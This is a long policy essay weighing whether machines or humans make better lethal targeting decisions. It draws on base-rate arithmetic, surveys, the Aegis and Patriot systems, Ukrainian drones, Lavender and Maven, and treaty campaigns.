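Hill and Gerras examine three reasons people give for trusting intuition. The first is that humans have some spiritual access to the truth, which no experiment could confirm or refute. The second is that evolution gave people useful gut feelings, but those feelings also produce systematic errors. They take the third reason, the intuition of experts, more seriously. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly match a fire to ones they remember, and that the best of them choose extremely well. But the psychologist Paul Meehl found that even crude statistical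 formulas predicted at least as accurately as clinical experts.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman offers a way to reconcile these findings. Experts develop reliable intuition if their environment is predictable, they can practise repeatedly, and they get prompt, clear feedback. Hill and Gerras point out that war seldom meets these conditions. An officer may never learn whether a man he spared or killed was a fighter. This is a strong argument against trusting an officer's instinct merely because he is experienced.

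Software learns from examples, and someone has to know the right answer to each one. Hill and Gerras expect a machine to learn from mistakes that would kill a soldier, but it cannot learn that it hit the wrong house if nobody finds out who was inside. Simulated battles give clear feedback, but only about situations their designers imagined.

In their second article, Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person who relies on software for advice. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others on hiring, in which people judged applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if an algorithm had selected them. If software affects soldiers in the same way, a person in the loop may supply less empathy than officers expect. But hiring is very different from choosing whom to attack, and the research does not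 show that a machine would make more compassionate choices.

In the last article, Hill and Gerras (2024) separate the claim that armed forces should not build machines that make lethal decisions from the claim that they cannot. They want to settle the second claim by having machines compete with human experts in complex simulated battles, with the aim of beating the best of them. They would give up only after repeated failure, which would probably take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

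This is a sensible way to resolve a dispute about performance. But they also tell planners to assume that machines will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war, and sooner than expected. That assumption is as untested as the one they criticise. Heller similarly predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments at Hill and Gerras's own college to question whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are yet suitable for planning major military operations. The experiments give some reason for caution, but planning an operation is a different task from identifying a target, and a system that plans badly could still identify targets well.

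### What "95 per cent certain" requires

Petraeus's figure resembles the "precision above 95% accuracy" that one senior officer demands in Lushenko's Modern War Institute article. But software that is right 95% of the time may leave a commander far less than 95% certain about a particular target.

Suppose a drone watches a town of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters. Its software correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. On average, it flags 47.5 of the 50 fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 civilians as fighters, which is also 47.5 people. If a commander knows only that the software has flagged someone, there is therefore a 50% chance that the person is a civilian.

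The result depends on what share of the people the software examines are fighters. The next table varies that share and keeps the software and the number of people the same.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

Statisticians use "precision" for the figure in the last column and "accuracy" for the share of all people whom the software classifies correctly. The officer's demand combined the two words. In the town with 50 fighters, software that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate, because 950 of the 1,000 people are civilians. For a commander to be 95% certain that each flagged person was a fighter, the software would have to classify 99.7% of the fighters and 99.7% of the civilians correctly.

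The same arithmetic applies to people. A soldier who was right 95% of the time would make just as many mistakes if he judged all 1,000 townspeople. But soldiers usually judge a smaller group who have already given them some reason for suspicion, such as men carrying weapons near the front line, and a larger share of that group are fighters. A commander could limit a machine to such a group too. The risk is greatest when software scans a whole population for a few fighters.

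A second check can help a great deal. Suppose a person who is also right 95% of the time examines only the 95 people the software flagged. On average, the person confirms about 45 fighters and two or three civilians, so about 95% of those confirmed are fighters. This assumes the person and the software make unrelated mistakes. If the person sees the same blurred picture or believes the software, the check may add very little. A second machine with a different sensor might be more independent than a soldier looking at the first machine's screen.

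Even 95% certainty about the target would not meet Petraeus's other condition, "no civilians", because the software may correctly identify a fighter but fail to detect a family in the next room.

### Fewer mistakes per attack, more deaths

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still kill more people by mistake if it is used more often. Suppose human crews make 100 attacks a month and hit the wrong people in ten of them. Autonomous weapons halve the error rate to 5%, but because they are cheap and need few operators, the force makes 400 attacks a month, and 20 of them hit the wrong people. The number of mistaken attacks would fall only if the force made fewer than 200 attacks a month.

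Software has already made it easier to find more targets. Hill and Gerras quote an intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. "Because of the system, the targets never end," he said, adding that another 36,000 were waiting. Lavender is a decision-support system, so machines other than autonomous weapons could also multiply attacks. But if people no longer had to approve each attack, a force would lose one of the remaining limits on their number.

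Defenders can reply that the extra attacks may hit real military targets and shorten the war. A shorter war might save more civilians than the extra mistakes killed, but that depends on how commanders use the weapons, which cannot be inferred from a low error rate. The benefit could also disappear if robots made wars easier to start, as many respondents to the 2007 survey expected.

Mistakes are also more likely to happen together when every weapon runs the same software. If 100 crews each carry out one attack with a 5% chance of hitting the wrong people, and their errors are unrelated, five attacks go wrong on average, and more than ten go wrong only about 1% of the time. If 100 drones instead share a flaw that makes them all hit the wrong people when it snows, and the chance of snow is 5%, the average is still five, but all 100 attacks go wrong one time in 20 and none go wrong the rest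 of the time.

A flaw like this could stay hidden through months of good results, and an enemy who discovered it could exploit it. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note in *Algorithmic Aversion* that software can keep operating incorrectly for a long time because it lacks the awareness that might lead a person to stop after the first strange result. They also mention several incidents in which the Patriot air-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

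People make shared mistakes too, especially when they rely on the same false report. Once engineers find a flaw in software, they can correct every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers. Shared software is therefore most dangerous when a weapon is new or the conditions are unfamiliar. After years of use in similar conditions, it might make a weapon more predictable than a large group of soldiers.

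### What a better machine would not answer

In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting. He doubted that robots could distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. He also criticised researchers who describe robots in human terms, because this encourages people to overestimate what the machines understand. The same criticism could apply to the word "ethical" in "ethical governor", since the governor compares statements with rules.

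Better performance would answer much of Sharkey's doubt about distinction. Recognition software has improved since 2012, and Ukrainian crews now use it routinely to find vehicles and equipment. It is harder to recognise that a man has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, because his legal status depends on his condition and on what he is doing. Better performance would only partly resolve the problem of proportionality, since even a machine that predicted casualties perfectly would need people to decide how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

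In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war and human rights law imply a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined that the particular attack is legitimate. This duty would apply however few mistakes the machine made. Many people would similarly object to a program that convicted defendants without a judge, even if it made fewer mistakes, because they think a defendant is entitled to have someone consider the case. But soldiers owe an enemy fighter much less than a court owes a defendant, and may lawfully kill him in his sleep without considering anything he might say.

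Better machines would only partly answer Robert Sparrow's objection about the responsibility gap. They would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but there would still be nobody to hold responsible for those that remained. Sparrow is also sceptical that people will stay in charge of the machines they fight beside. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the prediction that future military teams will be "minotaurs", in which artificial intelligence directs people. This prospect is awkward for defenders of Arkin's argument, because if better decisions are reason enough to let a machine choose targets, they also seem to be a reason to let it order soldiers to attack.

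Better performance also would not answer the objection that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. One form of this objection is that a machine reduces a person to data. Another, which Rosendorf and colleagues quote from the political scientist Frank Sauer, is that a machine "has no conception of what its action means". A third is that the victim loses any chance of mercy, because a soldier might decide not to shoot but a machine only applies a criterion set in advance.

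These forms are not equally strong. If the first were right, much ordinary artillery fire would also be wrong. The loss of mercy is partly a question of results, since designers could program a weapon to spare more people than the law requires, although nobody could persuade it to make an exception. Sauer's point does distinguish machines from people, because a gunner who never sees his victims still knows what it means to kill. But it is unclear why someone must have that understanding during the attack rather than when a commander decides to release the weapon.

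T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, rejects the objection in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. He doubts that death by machine has less dignity than death by a person, who may kill out of fatigue, anger or prejudice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human killers usually show respect, but a weaker one to Sauer, who can accept that many soldiers show none and still hold that a machine cannot show any.

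A bigger difficulty for the dignity objection is that more people may die if humans make the decisions. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a battle and a machine would kill five. Anyone who rejects the machine for the sake of dignity must explain why five more people should die so that a human can decide. The civilians might prefer the lower risk. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) warns leaders against using artificial intelligence as a substitute for conscience, but adds that the dilemma "cuts both ways" if refusing to use it would forgo a reasonable chance to reduce civilian harm. Dignity may justify some additional deaths, but the objection leaves open how many.

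### How far opposition depends on mistakes

Rosendorf and colleagues tested how much the expected rate of mistakes affects people's preference between remote-controlled and autonomous drones. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force suspects that there is a training camp in a village, and its commander can attack with either kind of drone. Participants said which one they would prefer the commander to use.

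The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The others read that data from earlier operations showed the risk was equal for the two drones, slightly higher for the remote-controlled drone, or much higher for it. One of the two groups told that the risk was equal also read that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

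Only 7% of those who read nothing about risk chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds that they would choose it, and telling them that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians raised the odds about another tenfold. These ratios imply that support rose from 7% to roughly 13%, and then to about 60%. A bigger safety advantage made no statistically significant difference.

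Many Americans evidently object because they expect the machine to make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 people, participants put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine even when it is more reliable than the alternative, so an objection based on expected mistakes doesn't qualify. But about 40% of the participants rejected the autonomous drone even after reading that it was less likely to hit civilians. Some may not have believed the data. Others wrote that killing should be done "by human hands" or that computers lack compassion, though these comments came from the group that had read nothing about risk.

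Telling people about accountable officers did not increase support. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but that belief did not predict which drone they preferred. The responsibility gap may matter less to the public than to philosophers, or one sentence about accountable officers may have been too little to reassure people.

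The results on dignity are mixed. People who scored higher on concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. However, one of the three questions behind that score asked whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, which comes close to asking about autonomous weapons directly. Of the people asked to compare the drones, 71% saw no difference in dignity, although 41% thought it less ethical for the computer program to do the killing. Some people object on principle, but most people do not seem to think of the objection as a matter of dignity.

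These findings may not apply well to soldiers, and Rosendorf and colleagues note that military attitudes may differ substantially. In both the 2007 survey and Lushenko's experiment, some military resistance to autonomy remained even when the researchers specified how well the machine would behave. Better performance would probably persuade some military objectors but not others.

### The missing comparison

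Participants in the drone experiment only had to accept the researchers' figures. Commanders have no such figures, because nobody appears to have published a test comparing the mistakes that soldiers and an autonomous weapon make when given the same targets under combat conditions. Simulations of the ethical governor could show whether it applied its rules correctly, but not whether it would mistake fewer civilians for fighters than an infantry platoon does.

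There is also little public evidence about current systems. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview about the Pentagon's effort to bring artificial intelligence into its operations, the interviewee recalls that people argued about the project without concrete examples of what it delivered on the battlefield. Ukrainian crews routinely use recognition software, but a person confirms the target, so this use does not show how often the software would be right on its own.

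A useful test of whether machines decide better than humans would have to include people who surrender, civilians who behave oddly and an enemy who tries to deceive the sensors. It would have to record the fighters that the machine and the human each missed as well as the civilians each hit, because otherwise a weapon that never fired would get a perfect score. It should also compare the machine with a remote operator who has the same sensors and is equally safe, or the benefits of keeping soldiers out of danger would be wrongly attributed to autonomy.

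Even then, the test would measure mistakes per attack, whereas Simpson and Müller's standard concerns the overall risk to enemy civilians, which also depends on how often each force attacks. Ukrainian units could begin by comparing mistakes. Each time a crew confirms or rejects a target that software has proposed, the unit can compare the crew's judgement directly with the software's, and later footage of the strike may sometimes show which was right.

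## What happens to human judgement when speed matters

Armed forces have delegated some lethal decisions without waiting for such a comparison, mainly where a person would be too slow or out of contact with the weapon. An officer can object to machines choosing whom to kill and still switch one on when missiles are approaching, because a careful human decision is useless once the missiles have hit the ship.

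### Ships with seconds to respond

Many warships carry a gun such as the American Phalanx as a last defence. It has its own radar, and in automatic mode it can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for approval. Someone who opposes machines that kill people may accept a gun that shoots at missiles, although it could kill an aircraft's crew if it mistook the aircraft for a missile.

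The case for delegating the decision to a machine here rests mostly on how little time the crew have. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound, like those in Montgomery's story about the destroyer, covers about a kilometre every second. If the ship's radar first detects a group of them 20 kilometres away, the crew have about 20 seconds. An operator who takes five seconds to check and approve each shot can approve four at most, and the last approval comes too late to help.

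Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, can also fire without approval. Montgomery explains that before a deployment the crew write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules based on a radar contact's position, course, speed and transponder reply, and on whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. A rule might treat a contact as hostile if it is fast and low, heads for the ship and sends no friendly reply. When a contact matches a rule, the system can select a weapon and launch it.

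The crew therefore use their judgement early, while they still have time to argue about the rules. But they have to foresee what they will encounter, and they should rewrite the rules whenever the ship moves to a region with different threats.

In practice the US Navy does not let Aegis fire by itself. It keeps a person in the loop, and a switch with a physical key can disable the missile launchers. Operators explained to Montgomery that they believed the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer and that they did not trust the system enough. Radar can show false contacts and miss real ones, especially near a coast, and many operators did not understand how their own rules would interact.

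Montgomery thinks this caution grows more dangerous as missiles get faster, and that it requires a captain to be nearly omniscient. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators distrust it too much. Still, for decades the Navy has had a machine that could make these decisions, and has usually chosen not to let it. The need for speed is a reason to delegate them, but not a decisive one.

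### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine the usual problem is losing the link between pilot and drone. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, says Russian jamming often cuts the signal shortly before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays his interview with Business Insider, describes a remedy called target lock. The pilot identifies the target by eye and marks it on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target the pilot chose.

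Drones can also lose contact with their operators without being jammed. The Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its connection in a steep dive. Ukraine said that some drones in its Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 used artificial intelligence to reach their targets after losing contact with their operators.

Target lock takes little away from human judgement, because a person has already seen and chosen the target, as with a homing missile aimed at a particular ship. The pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears in the last few seconds, but a pilot without a link to the weapon could not do that anyway.

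A drone that searches for its own target takes over much more from the operator. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it then looks for and identifies the target on its own. He warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could turn it against friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary for some time.

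It is unclear how often Ukrainian drones already choose their own targets. Zhluktenko says every system now in use keeps significant human involvement, especially in selecting the target. But UNN quotes the view that artificial intelligence helps with "target selection and recognition" in practically every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units make public. Both could be right if a person picks a convoy from earlier footage and the software only recognises it when the drone arrives. If the software picks one truck out of many on a road, the weapon is autonomous.

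The available figures do not separate these cases. According to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, Ukraine's defence ministry reported that strikes guided by artificial intelligence had increased tenfold that year. Many of them may have used only target lock. The ministry has also run large trials in which a small drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. A drone that can do this can find a target, whether or not a pilot confirms it.

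Jamming does not force an army to delegate targeting decisions to machines. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pressure to delegate is greater for flights beyond the cable's reach and for groups of drones too large for any team of pilots to steer.

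### From Selva's objection to an autonomous-warfare command

American generals have faced the same pressure. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". His reasons were that Americans take their values to war, that the law requires proportionate and discriminate action, and that people might unleash robots they did not know how to control. He also predicted a "raucous debate" inside the Pentagon, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript.

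Selva supported some military uses of autonomy. Minutes earlier he had praised what artificial intelligence could do for command and for machines that interact in space and cyberspace, "where speed is of the essence". He also wanted the United States to study lethal robots so that it could exploit weaknesses in an enemy's.

The senator who questioned Selva had said that Pentagon policy barred any machine from lethal action without a human in the loop, and Selva said he favoured "keeping that restriction". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, has never contained that restriction, so Selva was defending a stricter rule than the one in force. This may be why his statement seems further from later policy than it was.

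On 29 April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command for autonomous warfare", a joint organisation beneath one of the existing major commands. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) adds that the department wanted $54.6 billion in the next budget for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before.

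Defense One (2026) reported in June that a Senate committee's defence bill would create a full command for unmanned systems under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. On 30 September Hegseth announced such a command, called Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also set up a temporary team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it. The September plan appears to have replaced the smaller one from April.

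As of early December 2026, the command did not yet exist. A 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says officials have approved the command's mission. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires a new law, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

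The command's name suggests a sharper break with Selva than its mission does. The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, which include drones that people pilot remotely. Neither the memo's mission statement nor Hegseth's announcement changes who must approve an attack. The command could still make delegation to machines more common, since it would have money and its own career specialists. A force that buys more drones than it has pilots will also want some of those drones to fly and fight on their own.

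Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems to expand. Combat could provide some of the missing evidence about how machines perform, but their mistakes would harm people on the battlefield.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Supporters of delegation can argue that it is nothing new, because commanders already set conditions for firing without approving each shot. Will Thibeau makes this case in The Blaze, using the example of air defenders' weapons control statuses, which range from "weapons hold", the strictest, to "weapons free", the loosest. He would apply the same statuses to machines.

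Commanders might set the statuses carelessly, but Thibeau replies that this objection "proves too much", because the public already trusts the same officers to set the same statuses for human gunners, and civilians die when those officers choose badly. He wants official doctrine to let commanders choose the looser statuses only where targets are easy to tell from civilians. Each status would then be a decision that a particular commander is responsible for.

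This is good evidence that soldiers do not normally ask permission for every shot, and it gives an inquiry something definite to examine. But the statuses were written for people, who fill in what the statuses leave out.

War at sea is Thibeau's best case, but even there a machine that applied the statuses literally could attack a neutral cargo ship, because "weapons free" permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. A human gunner knows that neutral ships are off limits without being told in each order. Designers could add that rule, but the machine would then have to identify neutral ships, which is harder than telling friend from foe.

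Thibeau assumes the Taiwan Strait will have little civilian traffic during a declared war. It is a major shipping route in peacetime, so the assumption depends on merchant ships leaving before anyone releases the weapons. A "weapons free" order might be reckless late on the first day of a war but reasonable a month later.

A commander can also change a human crew's status by radio. If a convoy of refugees puts to sea, the commander orders "weapons hold" and the gunners stop. A drone whose link the enemy has jammed keeps the status it had at launch. A short time limit on its attacks gives much of the same protection as a change of status, because the commander has to forecast conditions for only 20 minutes, for example, instead of six hours.

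Thibeau would use "weapons hold" in a city, so that a human authorises each attack. Ramos likewise thinks autonomous weapons suit open water better than streets. But "weapons hold" permits fire in self-defence, and it is not obvious what self-defence means for a machine. Arkin's checkpoint robot could do without that exception because it is replaceable. A robot guarding soldiers, however, would have to decide whether an approaching car was a threat, which is among the hardest judgements in a city.

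The scheme works only if commanders are willing to choose the stricter status even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In the same article, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch responded that a sole focus on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. If political leaders press for looser orders, machines will carry them out without the restraint a human gunner might show.

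### Patriot and automation bias

The US Army's use of Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 shows how a loose firing posture can go wrong even in the sky, where targets are supposed to be simple. The batteries were there to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classified each radar contact by its speed, altitude and, for aircraft, transponder signal, and marked suspected enemies as hostile on the operators' screens. Unlike the Navy with Aegis, the Army let the system run automatically while its crew supervised.

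Three friendly-fire incidents involved Patriot systems. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing the crews. In the other, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Montgomery quotes a pilot who was relieved because it was "one radar they can't target us with any more".

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that crews lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised the automatic way of operating. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would have made sense during a heavy missile attack. But in the first 30 days of the war there were only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

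Software looking for a few missiles among many friendly aircraft has the same problem as software looking for a few fighters in a town. If it mistook only one flight in 1,000 for an enemy missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones over those 30 days.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* divides it into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A Patriot crew that let the system fire at an aircraft wrongly marked as hostile made an error of commission, even though the crew followed the bad advice simply by not intervening.

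But the operators did have doubts. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, saw them wonder whether the missiles on their screens were real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". They had little time and no good way to check, and their superiors had told them to trust the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* would put that part of the blame on the organisation, because operators who trust software too much on orders are not showing a bias of their own.

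After the F/A-18 pilot's death, the Army told crews to stop using the fully automatic modes. This put people back in the loop during a war, while enemy missiles were still a threat. The Defense Science Board agreed that operators needed more control, but it expected future conflicts to be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft arriving together. Crews would then have more to check and less time for each decision.

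### Cadets, aircraft and advice that may be wrong

Giving people the final decision helps only if they can recognise bad advice. Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested this in May 2025 for *What is Human in Judgment?*. They invited 529 West Point cadets to take part online, and 236 did. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

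Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds without time pressure, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of either ten or seven seconds. In each round they first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

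The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. Some rounds had no advice. To measure automation bias, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
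| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516 rounds) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 rounds) |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the algorithm's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row understates the danger because it also counts rounds in which the algorithm was right. The third row covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience of it. By that measure, the cadets followed bad advice about one time in 12 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 12%) and the public more than one time in six (roughly 15% to 21%). The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

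The cadets also changed their answers more often with a well-tested adviser (8.5% of rounds) than with one still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often with both. This difference is the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust was closer to what the advice deserved. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a machine (6.5%) or a person (6.1%).

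The last row is harder to interpret. The researchers call it algorithm aversion and note that it was as common among cadets as among the public. But 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the design would have shown cadets the algorithm's advice, whether or not it contradicted them. If the 44.4% includes cadets who already had the right answer, many of them had no reason to switch and were not rejecting its advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

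It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military and AI training helped, but they did not test its effect. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than chance, and people who cannot do a task have more reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this, but the main analysis did not adjust for nationality, and chatbots became widely familiar between the two surveys.

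Seven seconds is less time than many real crews have, but nobody would die if a cadet was wrong, and no superior was demanding more targets. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show what happens to someone's attention in the tenth hour of a shift, after hundreds of correct recommendations. The researchers cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

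Perhaps the most important difference is that participants had to answer before they saw the advice. An officer using targeting software usually sees its proposal first and then has to look for reasons to disagree. Answering first, as well as their training, may have contributed to the cadets' results. An armed force could do the same by asking a reviewer to classify a target before showing them the software's classification.

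### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel's forces used two decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to review each target Lavender proposed. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, considers this probably incorrect. It says the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that human commanders had decided to require.

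The dispute matters less than it seems. If commanders accept targets that are 80% likely to be fighters, about 20 of every 100 such targets will be mistakes, and a reviewer who only confirms that a target meets the standard will approve them all, however long he takes. The main human judgement was then the choice of 80%, which someone made before any particular person appeared on a screen. That choice resembles a weapons control status more than a decision about a target. The two explanations are also compatible, since a force could both set a low standard and review quickly.

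A long list of targets puts pressure on reviewers to work fast. Ten reviewers who worked 12 hours a day and spent 20 minutes on each target would need 100 days to get through the 36,000 that the Israeli intelligence officer said were waiting. At 30 seconds per target, they would finish in two and a half days. A commander who expects to attack the whole list within a month doesn't have to order reviewers to hurry.

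The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

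If American forces did identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as the *Washington Post* reported, that was about one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many people could review targets at once, and planners may have studied some of them for years. But when 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer people might notice that something is wrong. Some of the other 1,980 were presumably doing routine work that software does better, but others would have been considering the same target from a different perspective.

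This argument often includes the war's worst known case of civilian deaths, a cruise missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed 155 children and staff, according to Common Dreams, which attributes it to the United States. News coverage of military AI has repeatedly mentioned the strike alongside Maven.

Whether artificial intelligence caused the strike is a separate question. Common Dreams cites the school as an example of why people worry about fast, software-assisted targeting, but it does not report that software proposed the building or misidentified it. American forces used Maven widely in the war, so it may have been involved, but this has not been established. The mistake could have come from a recognition error, from old information that people had entered years earlier, or from nobody having time to look at correct information. These causes would call for different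 remedies, and only in the first case would the software itself have misjudged the target.

To find out, investigators would need records showing how the school got onto a target list, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. Even if the software only passed on an outdated entry, it may have contributed by getting that entry to a commander faster than anyone could check it.

### When approval protects judgement

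*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The evidence supports them. Requiring a person to approve each attack protects judgement only if that person has time to look and can check the target against something other than the software's own output. The Patriot crews had neither, while the Ukrainian pilot who marks a truck before losing the link usually has both, even though the drone makes the final approach alone.

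A person in the loop may therefore sometimes exercise less judgement than one outside it. A reviewer who approves 500 proposals in a shift may contribute less than a captain who spends an afternoon deciding which rules Aegis should follow and then lets it fire. However, the captain gives up the chance to stop a particular mistake, which the reviewer still has.

Having a person approve targets without really checking them can be worse than openly letting the machine decide, because the approval makes the process look safer and leaves someone to blame. Officers who would never release an autonomous weapon over a city might accept a decision-support system there because they expect a person to check every target. If the checks are too quick to catch mistakes, those officers have accepted most of what they objected to in the autonomous weapon.

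A force can measure whether its checks work. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to test whether screeners are paying attention. A targeting centre could add known false targets to its reviewers' queue, with safeguards to prevent an attack on them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject almost none, the centre needs to slow down, give reviewers independent information or stop claiming that a human makes the decision.

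## How campaigners have used the military objection

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have tried to use military doubts to put pressure on governments. Soldiers are useful allies because people who want to restrict a weapon are often told they do not understand war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made a similar charge in February 2026, after China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. He warned that United Nations negotiations might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

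A human rights lawyer can reply to Horowitz with legal arguments, but a retired officer can more easily claim to know what a commander needs. If he says an army can fight well without autonomous weapons, a minister has to weigh one military opinion against another. It is also harder to accuse him of indifference to soldiers' lives. But an officer who left the army 20 years ago may know less about targeting software than the official he is trying to persuade.

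### The generals who opposed landmines

Retired officers had already contributed to the campaign against landmines. On 3 April 1996, fifteen retired senior American officers published an open letter to President Bill Clinton as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The officers argued that armies had enough other weapons to do without anti-personnel mines, and that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane.

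This undercut the main argument for keeping the mines, that troops needed them for protection. The signatories were hard to dismiss as naive because they had commanded large forces, and because mines had killed and maimed many American soldiers in Vietnam.

The letter did not bring the United States into the treaty. Clinton announced in May 1996 that he would seek an international ban, but he wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. The serving Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed giving them up. Other governments, frustrated by slow progress at the UN, negotiated the treaty separately and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States stayed out but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile.

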